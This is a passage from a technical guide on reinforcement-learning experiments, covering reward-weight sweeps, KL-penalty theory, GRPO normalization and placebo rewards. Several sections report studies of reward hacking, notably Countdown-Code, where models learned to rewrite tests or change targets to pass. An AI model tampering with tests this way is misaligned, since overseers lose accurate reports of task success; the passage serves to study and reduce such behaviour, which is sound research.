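Removing a reward term compares only two weights, the current one and zero. A *coefficient sweep* retrains the model at several weights. If the behaviour rate rises or falls steadily as the weight increases, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a difference between two weights. With a KL penalty, theory also predicts how the rate should vary with the weight, which helps to distinguish a behaviour that the reward favours from one that the model already had.

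### Choosing the weights

A first sweep might use 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the current weight. Spacing the nonzero weights by a roughly constant factor covers a wide range with few arms, which helps when the experimenter doesn't know how large a change in weight it takes to affect the behaviour. If the behaviour's rate changes mostly between 0.3 and 1, a follow-up sweep can put more arms there. The sweep also needs an arm at exactly zero, because under GRPO a tiny weight can act very differently from no weight.

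Runs at intermediate weights show how the behaviour's rate changes across the range, but they make the estimate of the total change less precise. Suppose there is enough compute for 30 runs and the rate rises linearly with the weight. With 15 runs at each end of the range, the estimate of the total rise has a standard error of 0.37σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With five runs at each of six evenly spaced weights, the standard error is 0.53σ. But runs at only the two ends would miss a rate that rises and then falls.

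| Shape of the curve | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | The term promotes the behaviour | Whether it changes the incentive or only the speed of learning |
| Sudden jump | A different policy becomes best at some weight | Whether the response is smooth but steep, or more seeds tip over |
| Plateau | The weight no longer matters in this range | Whether the behaviour is saturated, another term suffices, or the software cancels the weight |
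| Rise, then fall | A strong term disrupts something | Whether the agent has stopped doing the task |

Plotting each run individually helps with the first two shapes, because a mean can hide runs that fall into two groups. Task success is the natural check for a reversal.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports an abrupt change in reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer did not intend) in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its method has two coefficients, one of which controls how strongly the reward model compresses information. For each coefficient, signs of reward hacking appeared below 0.1 and were absent at 0.1 and above. Such a sweep shows only that the threshold lies between two tested values.

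### The prediction for a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let R(y) be the total reward for response y. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

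R(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Hence log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant, and the optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

The constant cancels when we divide the probability of one response by that of another. Suppose that every response with the behaviour earns Δ more than every response without it. Adding up the probabilities in each group and taking the logarithm of their ratio gives

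log-odds under π* = log-odds under π₀ + Δ/β

where the log-odds of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The table applies this to a behaviour that the reference policy shows 1% of the time and that earns an extra 0.5.

| β | Δ/β | Log-odds | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −2.10 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5.40 | 99.6% |

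As β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a rare behaviour becomes nearly universal. The log-odds of the behaviour are linear in 1/β, although a plot of the raw rates appears to show a threshold. An abrupt-looking change in the rate therefore doesn't show that the agent discovered a new strategy at a particular weight.

When the reward is a weighted sum, each term makes its own contribution:

log-odds under π* = log-odds under π₀ + (w₁Δ₁ + … + wₖΔₖ)/β

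Here Δᵢ is the extra score that term i gives the behaviour before weighting. At a fixed β, the log-odds are linear in each weight.

### Intercept and slope

One trained policy is not enough to tell whether a behaviour came from the reference policy or the reward. At β = 0.1, the habit in the table has a rate of 60%, but so does a habit that the reference policy already showed 60% of the time and that earns no extra reward. Training at other values of β distinguishes the two. The rewarded habit falls to 11% at β = 0.2 and rises to 99.6% at β = 0.05, while the inherited one stays at 60%.

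On a plot of the behaviour's log-odds against 1/β, the intercept is the log-odds under the reference policy and the slope is Δ. The experimenter can measure the intercept without training by sampling from the reference policy, and can estimate Δ by scoring those samples with the reward functions. If the trained policies show the behaviour far more often than expected from these two values, the stated objective does not fully explain the behaviour.

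Sweeping β changes the influence of every reward term at once, so it cannot identify which term rewards the behaviour. To identify it, the experimenter varies one term's weight and keeps β fixed. The slope is then Δᵢ/β, and the intercept at zero weight combines the effects of the reference policy and all the other terms.

The line is exactly straight only if the behaviour earns the same bonus in every response. Otherwise, Δ/β in the formula becomes the difference between log E₀[exp(R/β)] for responses with the behaviour and the same quantity for responses without it. Here E₀ is an average over the reference policy's responses. The difference depends on the average rewards when β is large and on the highest rewards when β is small.

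The curve can therefore reverse even at the exact optimum. Suppose responses that use a risky method earn a reward of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, while all other responses always earn 0.3. At β = 1, the optimal policy uses the risky method slightly less than the reference policy does, with odds 0.87 times as high. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 110 times the reference policy's, because the optimal policy can concentrate on the risky responses that succeed.

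This last step assumes that the policy can choose which responses succeed. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the formula for whole trajectories when the environment is deterministic, as it is when a language model only adds tokens to a text. An agent whose search tool returns random results cannot choose which results it gets. In that case, the formula applies at each step, with Q(s, a) in place of the total reward.

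The formula multiplies β by the KL penalty for a whole response, but some programs average the penalty over tokens. For 500-token responses, a coefficient of 0.05 in such a program is equivalent to a β of 0.0001 in the formula.

### When training misses the predicted optimum

The formula describes the optimal policy, which a finite training run may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is likely when β is small and rewards are binary. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's mix of correct answers, but a network can get nearly the same reward by putting almost all its probability on one correct answer, which is much easier to learn. The behaviour rate then depends heavily on whether that answer shows the behaviour.

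A KL penalty can increase an unwanted behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a checker accepts both honest solutions and hacks. Both earn the same reward (Δ = 0), so the optimal policy keeps the base model's mix of the two. In one setting, however, the learning process had pushed the share of hacks among accepted answers about 0.10 below the base model's. Raising β to 0.3 eliminated this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over 10 seeds.

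Two penalties with the same theoretical optimum can also produce different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy to the current model after each iteration with keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty weight β by the iteration number. Each reset adds another factor of exp(R/β), so after i iterations both methods should reach π₀ · exp(iR/β). In practice, dividing β by the iteration number worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference.

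A strong penalty may also prevent the agent from finding a behaviour that would be rewarded. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept the penalty coefficient β for Dr. GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter summarization model. Higher values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A low behaviour rate at high β is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter also checks how often the behaviour appeared during training.

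### Test tampering in Countdown-Code

An experiment can also vary the intercept while keeping the reward fixed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown puzzle into a programming task in which the model writes its solution to one file and a second file contains the test. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by rewriting the test or changing the target number.

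Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on this task. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated, before running the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, ended with a cheating rate above 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data, its rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

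Every arm rewarded cheating, so the incentive alone did not determine the outcome. The KL formula predicts cheating even from a clean start. If cheating begins at one in a million responses and earns an extra reward of 1, its predicted rate at β = 0.05 is 99.8%. But at that starting rate, a run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once. A behaviour can therefore need both a reward and a starting model that produces it often enough for training to reinforce.

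Khalifa and colleagues varied the dose by fine-tuning three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Cheating emerged latest in the 5% arm. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three arms eventually reached a rate of about 0.8, so the dose mainly affected timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% arm levelled off at about 0.19 while the others reached roughly 0.5, so the dose seems to have affected the final rate. An early evaluation would not have distinguished these two outcomes.

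They also tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on detected cheating. A cheating solution earned 1 minus the penalty, while an honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0. All three penalties brought cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The trend also appeared on programming problems outside the training task, where the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one benchmark and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another.

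### Entropy bonuses and action penalties

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every output the same probability. More generally, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π₀(a)

A KL penalty therefore combines an entropy bonus with a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference policy. An entropy bonus alone does not include that reward, so the intercept depends on how many outputs show the behaviour, whether or not the starting model ever produced them.

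The softmax formula helps explain why Jiang and colleagues saw meaningless text at an entropy coefficient α of 0.005 but not at 0.001. Suppose one token out of 150,000 is sensible and its advantage over each of the others is Δ. The formula gives the sensible token a probability of one half when Δ = α · ln 150,000, or about 11.9α. The token therefore needs an advantage of about 0.06 at α = 0.005, but only about 0.012 at α = 0.001. Many tokens in a long solution probably affect the reward too little to have an advantage of 0.06. This calculation is rough because it treats all the other tokens as equally bad.

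The best coefficient may also change during a run. In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. The next two versions added an entropy bonus, but small coefficients did not prevent the collapse and large ones produced incoherent text. Verma concludes that no constant coefficient is stable because the pressure towards low entropy varies over training. Two versions of one agent are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they are a good reason to measure each run in a sweep at several checkpoints.

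Penalties on actions, such as jerky movement or high effort, can change behaviour by hindering learning as well as by changing what is optimal. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, separated these effects in four simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their reward is

(1 − w) · task reward + w · behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward favours smooth, low-effort movement. With w = 0.25 from the start, agents succeeded 62.1% of the time. Agents that first learned the task at w = 0 and then moved to the same final reward succeeded 97.6% of the time. They also earned more of the full reward, 0.349 compared with 0.282, so the agents that faced the penalties from the start had not found the best policy for their own objective. An ordinary sweep would have shown a steep drop in success at w = 0.25 and made the penalties look incompatible with the task.

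These results average over only three seeds per task, but the difference is large. The way Freitag and colleagues define w also affects how a sweep looks. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 triples it but makes the behaviour reward nine times as strong relative to the task reward, because the task reward's weight falls at the same time.

### The critical weight

Without a regularizer, an exact optimizer can switch abruptly from one behaviour to another. In the two-state loop example, finishing is worth 10 and looping forever with a plain bonus of w is worth w/(1 − γ²), so the two choices tie at

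w = 10(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this critical weight is 1.9. The optimal policy always finishes at w = 1.89 and never finishes at w = 1.91, although the returns are almost identical. At γ = 0.99 the critical weight is only 0.199, so a bonus of 1, which would be harmless at γ = 0.9, would keep the optimal policy from ever finishing. A correctly implemented potential-based term has no critical weight.

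An entropy bonus makes the switch gradual and also changes the value of w at which it happens. With α = 0.5, the optimal agent steps towards B on 16% of its visits to A when w = 1. At w = 1.9 it does so on 76% of visits rather than half, because every return to A offers another choice and so more entropy.

Comparing the critical weight with the weight at which trained agents switch can reveal a failure of learning. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example on a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. A pit four steps from the start ends the episode with a reward of R. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1. With γ = 0.95, the discounted return is 6.38 for going to the goal and 0.857R − 0.285 for going to the pit, so the pit is the better choice when R exceeds 7.77.

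At R = 20, agents trained with Q-learning went to the pit in all 10 seeds, as they should. At R = 5 they also went to the pit in all 10 seeds, although this was worth only about 4.0. They fell into the nearby pit so often that they rarely reached the goal or learned its value. Jueng reports first misreading this as reward hacking. Someone who looked only at a sweep of the trained agents would put the switch at R = 5 or below and might conclude that the reward favoured the pit there.

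### Abrupt shifts at a fixed reward

A behaviour can also appear suddenly as the agent becomes more capable, even if the reward weights stay the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They mainly varied the agent's network size, and in some cases its training time, action precision or observation quality. Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did poorly on the true objective, and in four of these the decline was abrupt.

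In one traffic task, the reward was average speed and the true objective was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster but meant that the stopped car's passengers never arrived.

Three of the nine rewards included the right terms but weighted one of them too lightly, and a fourth underpenalized lane changes. Only the lane-change reward led to an abrupt decline. Pan and colleagues did not sweep these weights, so their results don't identify a critical weight for any term, but they suggest that a weight found to be safe with a small model may not be safe with a larger one.

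Later experiments with language models support the idea that capability and training settings affect when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) finds that changing the model size, learning rate or number of responses per prompt shifts the onset. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes closer to a dose-response test. Its models first hacked, then solved problems honestly for a while, and then returned to hacking. To make the competing honest reward scarcer, the experimenters capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made the return to hacking steadily earlier in both models tested, although the shift may look sudden within a run.

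### How normalization cancels a weight

The effective weight of a reward term may differ from the weight the experimenter sets. For example, if four correct answers to one prompt each earn 1 and two of them also earn a style bonus of 0.1, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a bonus of 0.01, the mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are the same. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version gives ±0.87 for both bonuses.) With a bonus of zero, all four advantages are zero.

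The weight has more effect in a group with both correct and wrong answers. If one answer of each kind gets the style bonus of 0.1, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the two correct answers differ in advantage by 0.20. With a bonus of 0.01, they differ by 0.02. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives, for a method that rewards agreement with the majority answer, that the weight of the extra reward cancels when every response agrees, but generally not otherwise.

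The term's effective strength therefore changes as the model improves. If a model solves a prompt half the time, all four answers are correct in about 6% of groups. At a 95% success rate, this rises to 81%. When all four answers are correct, even a tiny style bonus determines the whole update. A curve that jumps between zero and the smallest weight, then stays flat, is a likely sign of this problem.

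Normalization also complicates the sweep of cheating penalties by Khalifa and colleagues. In a group with honest and cheating solutions but no failures, the standard formula gives the same advantages for every penalty p above zero. In a group of cheats and failures, cheating always gets a positive advantage. The size of p matters in groups with all three outcomes. With one honest solution, one cheat and two failures, the cheat's advantage is positive if p is below 2/3 and negative if p is above it. Differences in the formatting reward could change this, but the example shows how increasing the penalty smoothly can produce a threshold.

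Normalization can change the final policy as well as the size of each step. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicts where training with a diversity bonus will settle. With four responses per group, dividing by the standard deviation lowers the predicted value from 0.875 to 0.686. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. With only two responses per group, the division preserves only the sign of their reward difference.

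Without division by the standard deviation, the size of a reward's weight again affects the size of the advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* points out that normalization gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 similar advantages to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its training improved faster with advantages computed only by subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor.

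Switching from GRPO's normalization to Dr. GRPO's changes which prompts matter most. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a prompt's influence is proportional to the standard deviation σ of its rewards under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has 44% as much influence as one it solves half the time under GRPO, and 19% as much under Dr. GRPO. An experimenter who changes the reward weight and the normalization together therefore cannot attribute the result to either.

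Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch is a compromise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) scored recommendations by the share of up to 40 people who had chosen an item. Normalizing each group could make one person's vote count as much as all 40. One run with group-level scaling and no control of response length diverged (its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47), while a run with a batch-level scale kept improving. In other runs, group-level scaling worked better. For a sweep, the cleanest option is to calculate one scale from the arm with the current weight and use it in every arm.

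### Normalizing each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize every reward term within the group before adding them:

A = w₁ · (r₁ − mean of r₁)/(std of r₁) + … + wₖ · (rₖ − mean of rₖ)/(std of rₖ)

GDPO then normalizes A over the whole batch. It applies the weights after the first division, so the style term in a group of four correct answers contributes ±w rather than ±1. GDPO also preserves differences that GRPO erases. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as responses with totals of 0 and 2. Under GDPO, a response that wins on two separate terms gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single term.

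Changing a weight can still have little effect when its term is easy to satisfy. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct mathematics and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. They tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME problems, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either training algorithm. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. Normalization cannot fully explain this, since GDPO's curve was flat too. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, so the plateau probably reflects saturation. The sweep covers only a factor of four and includes no run with the length weight set to zero.

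Changing the form of the reward had a larger effect. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, with that reward at full weight, the share of overlong AIME answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO. Lowering the weight of this conditional reward steadily increased the share.

Normalizing each reward term magnifies trivial differences, so a correct answer that is slightly too long can be penalized more than a wrong one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight responses, where correct answers can also earn a length reward. If all eight are correct and one has a lower length score than the rest, its combined score is −2.47, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. If four are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

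To test the practical effect, Leng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GDPO on several tasks, then set the weights of all such secondary rewards to zero. Mathematics scores rose by 7.9 points and writing scores fell by 5.3. Their method, CONCUR, keeps the secondary rewards but prevents them from reversing the order set by the main reward. By default, it also gives equal secondary scores to all responses that earn the maximum main reward.

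Verma tried a similar method, also called GDPO, in four versions of the search agent, and none beat the ordinary weighted sum. Verma attributes this to correlations between the rewards, since trajectories that search well also tend to have better evidence and higher costs. But one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four results don't establish that the correlations were the cause.

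Leaving out the division can also fail. In a tool-use experiment by Liu and colleagues, correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time with GRPO, 81% with GDPO, and 0% when GRPO was used without the division. An experimenter could easily conclude from the last result that the format reward has no effect.

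With any algorithm, it helps to log the realized dose, which for each prompt is the average advantage of responses with the behaviour minus that of responses without it. Plotting the behaviour rate against the realized dose shows whether the arms received different doses. This comparison is most useful early in training, before differences between the policies affect the advantages.

### Learning rate and reward clipping

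Without normalization, doubling every reward has the same effect on plain gradient descent as doubling the learning rate. The Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, largely cancels this uniform change, but not a change in one term's share of the reward. Raising one term's weight can therefore make a behaviour appear sooner, end up more common, or both.

A small grid of weights and learning rates can distinguish these possibilities. If low-weight runs reach the same behaviour rate as high-weight runs when given a higher learning rate or more steps, the weight mainly affected the speed of training, but if they level off at a lower behaviour rate, it affected where training ends. Comparing runs at a single step would confuse the two effects, as the cheating rates in Llama-3.2-3B show.

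Clipping the total reward can produce a plateau or even change which answers a bonus affects. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a style bonus adds 0.5 and the software limits the total to 1. Correct answers then earn 1 with or without the style. Wrong answers earn 0.5 with it and 0 without it, so the bonus encourages the style only in wrong answers. At a bonus of 1, a wrong answer in that style earns as much as a correct one, and raising the bonus further changes nothing. Clipping each term before adding them avoids this interaction, but the weight keeps its intended effect only if the experimenter applies it after clipping.

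### Scaling two forms of shaping

In a 2023 humanoid study, Jeon and colleagues compared how sensitive ordinary and potential-based shaping are to their weights. They added one of the three shaping terms at a time and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. The potential-based versions gave much more consistent results. With large weights on the ordinary terms, the robot optimized the shaping reward at the expense of the baseline reward. Rewarding an upright posture did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

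This matches the theory, although using a shaping discount of 1 weakens the guarantee slightly. Even at ten times the tuned weight, the remaining incentive to hold the target height is only about 1% of the maximum reward for speed.

However, the two forms started from different tuned weights for upright posture, 5 in the ordinary version and 1 in the potential-based one. At the top of the sweep, standing upright therefore earned up to 50 per step in the ordinary version, five times the maximum reward for speed. The difference in starting weights may explain some of the difference in sensitivity.

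The sweep also measured policies by their baseline reward, but body height would be more informative for finding the source of a behaviour. If the ordinary term creates an incentive, height should move towards 0.60 metres as its weight increases, while the potential-based arms should stay near the 0.639 metres they reached at the tuned weight. Low sensitivity alone would not prove that a term leaves the incentives unchanged, because the agents that Freitag and colleagues trained on the task first also tolerated a wider range of weights, even though their penalties were not potential-based.

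## Testing whether the optimizer produced the behaviour

Every arm of a coefficient sweep uses the same optimizer, so a sweep can fail to show that the optimizer produced a behaviour. Two kinds of experiment test for this. One keeps the optimizer and replaces the reward with a *placebo reward*, which carries no information about what the agent did. The other, *optimizer substitution*, keeps the reward and changes one part of the learning algorithm.

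### What each design can show

A constant placebo reward makes every GRPO advantage zero, so any change in the policy must come from a regularizer. A random placebo reward, such as a coin flip for each response, produces nonzero advantages, so the algorithm updates the policy much as it would in a normal run. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to a prompt, as can be done with a single term, has the same effect.

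In optimizer substitution, the experimenter might turn off a normalization step or take one gradient step per batch instead of four. Because the parts of an optimizer interact, it is hard to tell what each one contributes. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore starts from a minimal algorithm, which samples one response per query in each round and uses the outcome reward directly as the training signal. An experimenter can add components to such a baseline one at a time, as add-one-in ablation does with reward terms.

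The table shows how to read the two designs together. "Appears" means that the behaviour becomes more common than in the starting model.

| Placebo reward, same optimizer | Real reward, changed optimizer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appears | Disappears | The changed part of the optimizer produces the behaviour |
| Appears | Still appears | Another part of the optimizer is enough, or the reward is also enough |
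| Does not appear | Still appears | The information in the reward produces the behaviour |
| Does not appear | Disappears | The reward and the optimizer produce it together |

An experimenter needs both the placebo and the substitution, because the reward and the optimizer may act together. In that case, running only the placebo would lead the experimenter to attribute the behaviour to the reward, while running only the substitution would lead them to attribute it to the optimizer. A fourth arm, with both the placebo and the changed optimizer, completes a two-by-two factorial and allows the experimenter to calculate the interaction.

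### Growing response length

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on examples, wrote longer responses as training went on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth may come from the GRPO loss, whereas many researchers had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

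That loss divides each response's contribution by its length, so every token in response i gets a weight of

Aᵢ / (number of tokens in response i)

Suppose two wrong answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 400, each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one, so the penalty per token is a quarter as large for the longer answer.

Suppose the two wrong answers are identical for 99 tokens, after which the short one stops and the long one continues. The penalty is 0.01 on stopping but 0.0025 on continuing, so the update makes continuing more likely. If both answers are correct, the signs are reversed and the update favours stopping. The loss therefore encourages long wrong answers and short correct ones, although the reward does not depend on length.

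Training with a random reward would not reveal this bias, because each response's average advantage would be zero and would stay zero after division by any length. The bias requires both the division and a reward that separates right answers from wrong ones. This combination is the last case in the table.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping the optimizer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by response length. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

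Both arms used the same reward, so the difference must come from the optimizer. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the group's standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Two more arms, each removing only one of the divisions, would isolate it. Responses still grew somewhat longer under Dr. GRPO, so the length bias explains only part of the growth.

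Switching to another algorithm may leave the suspected component in place. The formula for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, does not divide by response length. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the division in all of them. An experimenter who replaced GRPO with one of these implementations and saw the same growth in response length might wrongly conclude that the optimizer was not responsible.

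The same division can also shorten responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model separately with GRPO and GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), changing only the loss. GSPO measures how far the policy has moved on whole responses rather than on single tokens. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

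They attribute the shortening to clipping, a limit on how far an update can change the policy. GSPO applies this limit to whole responses, and with their settings it discards more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and among them the division by length favours shorter ones. Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. In a 7-billion-parameter text model, the average response was 3,940 tokens long with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO.

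Response length also depended on the training data. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's responses shortened when it trained on one dataset but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. The reward also penalized responses close to the maximum length. This penalty was the same in all arms, so it cannot explain the differences between the algorithms, but the experiment doesn't show how response length would have changed without it.

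### Random rewards in mathematics training

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known placebo experiment on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the change in accuracy after 300 training steps.

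| A response earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| it matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip is a strict placebo. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the answers rewarded for being wrong were close to the right ones. A response also had to contain a readable answer to earn that reward, so training partly rewarded correct formatting.

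The random reward raised accuracy more slowly than the true one. At step 150 it had added 15.6 points, compared with 28.8 for the true reward, so the gap between them depends on when they are compared. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. At zero, nothing changed, as expected, but at 0.001, accuracy still rose by the end of training. At that probability, more than 98% of groups of 16 responses get no reward and therefore produce no update. But when one response in a group is rewarded, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 3.9, so rare rewards still have a large effect.

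Training also changed how the model solved problems. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. With the random reward, this share gradually rose to 95.6%. With the true reward, it also rose at first, but later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The random-reward run suggests that the increase did not require any information about correctness, whereas the later decline probably did. Without that comparison, someone who saw only the early part of the true-reward run might have concluded that rewarding correct answers taught the model to write code.

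Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code improved accuracy. Before training, the model got 60.9% of problems right when it used code and 28% when it did not. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. In another test, they gave rewards only to responses without the word "python". The formatting reward then stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before.

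Using code more often can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy had stayed the same both with and without code, the rise in the share of responses using code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. This is a rough estimate, because the problems on which the model initially used code may have been easier than the others.

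### How clipping could amplify a habit

When a coin flip sets the reward, every response has the same average reward, so its average advantage is zero. The model still changed in a consistent direction, and Shao and colleagues proposed that a bias introduced by GRPO's clipping caused this.

GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The token contributes

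min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

to the objective, where A is the advantage and clip limits r to the given range. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, a token in a response with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once r exceeds 1.2. In a response with a negative advantage, this happens once r falls below 0.8. The purpose is to prevent one batch from changing the policy too much.

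With a random reward, positive and negative advantages are equally likely for every token. Their effects cancel only while r is within the limits.

| Ratio r | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | raises its probability | no effect | upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | raises its probability | lowers its probability | none |
| Above 1.2 | no effect | lowers its probability | downward |

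Clipping thus tends to return a token to its earlier probability. If that probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, only the upward effect can occur, because the token can't exceed the upper limit. A token at 0.85, for example, would have to rise above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. It can still fall below the lower limit of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, where clipping pushes it upward on average. A token at 0.5 can cross both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel.

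Clipping could therefore strengthen a habit that consists mostly of likely tokens, even if the reward doesn't favour it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the study's authors, adds that strengthening a habit raises scores only if the habit already works well, as using code does for this model.

Shao and colleagues then removed clipping in three ways. They disabled it in the software, enlarged the mini-batches, and reduced the number of responses per batch. The last two changes each left a single gradient step per batch of responses, so r was still 1 when the program computed the update and clipping never took effect. With clipping, the model became more accurate and wrote more code. This did not happen within 650 steps in any of the three runs without clipping.

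Using three methods strengthens this ablation because each has different side effects. Disabling clipping allows larger policy changes, for example, while enlarging the mini-batches reduces the number of updates. But repeated runs without clipping varied widely. Some improved by chance, though the team's slides on *Spurious Rewards* report little or no improvement on average. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, and the revised version of February 2026 names clipping bias as the explanation.

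### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained eight other models, and uninformative rewards, including random ones, almost never helped those from the Llama and OLMo families. GRPO clipped the updates of those models too, so clipping alone is not enough to raise accuracy.

This doesn't show that clipping had no effect on the other models, because accuracy is an indirect measure of habits. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses before training, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without, so strengthening that habit would have lowered its accuracy. To test whether clipping amplifies habits in general, an experimenter would have to measure a common habit in each model, whether or not that habit helps with mathematics.

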